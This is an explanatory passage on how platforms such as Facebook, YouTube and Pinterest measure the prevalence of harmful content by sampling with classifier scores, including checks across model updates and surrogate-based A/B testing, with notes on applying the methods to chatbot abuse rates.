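Wei and colleagues knew of only three platforms that publish prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. Facebook says it labels samples of content people have seen, but Wei and colleagues found its exact methods unclear. Meta has released open-source software for sampling with model scores, but it may not use that software for its published figures. YouTube is the clearest case of a platform that publishes prevalence and has explained how it uses a classifier to choose the sample.

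Pinterest has described its method in the most detail but keeps its rates confidential. It has measured prevalence every day for over a year, using between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day in three typical policy areas. Sampling by score as well as by views found 6 to 11 times as many positives as sampling by views alone.

When Pinterest updates the model that supplies the scores, it calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within their margins of error. In its simulations, a less accurate model widened the confidence intervals by up to 63% but left the estimates unbiased. A chatbot developer that sampled this way could replace its moderation model and still compare rates of abuse from before and after the change.

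Comparing two versions of a product takes more labels if each version gets its own labelled sample. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this. The company uses one labelled sample to estimate the share of positives at each model score, then applies those shares to the scores from each version. This could mislead a chatbot developer if the new version produced a kind of harm that the moderation model scores too low, so it is worth labelling a small sample from each version before relying on the comparison.
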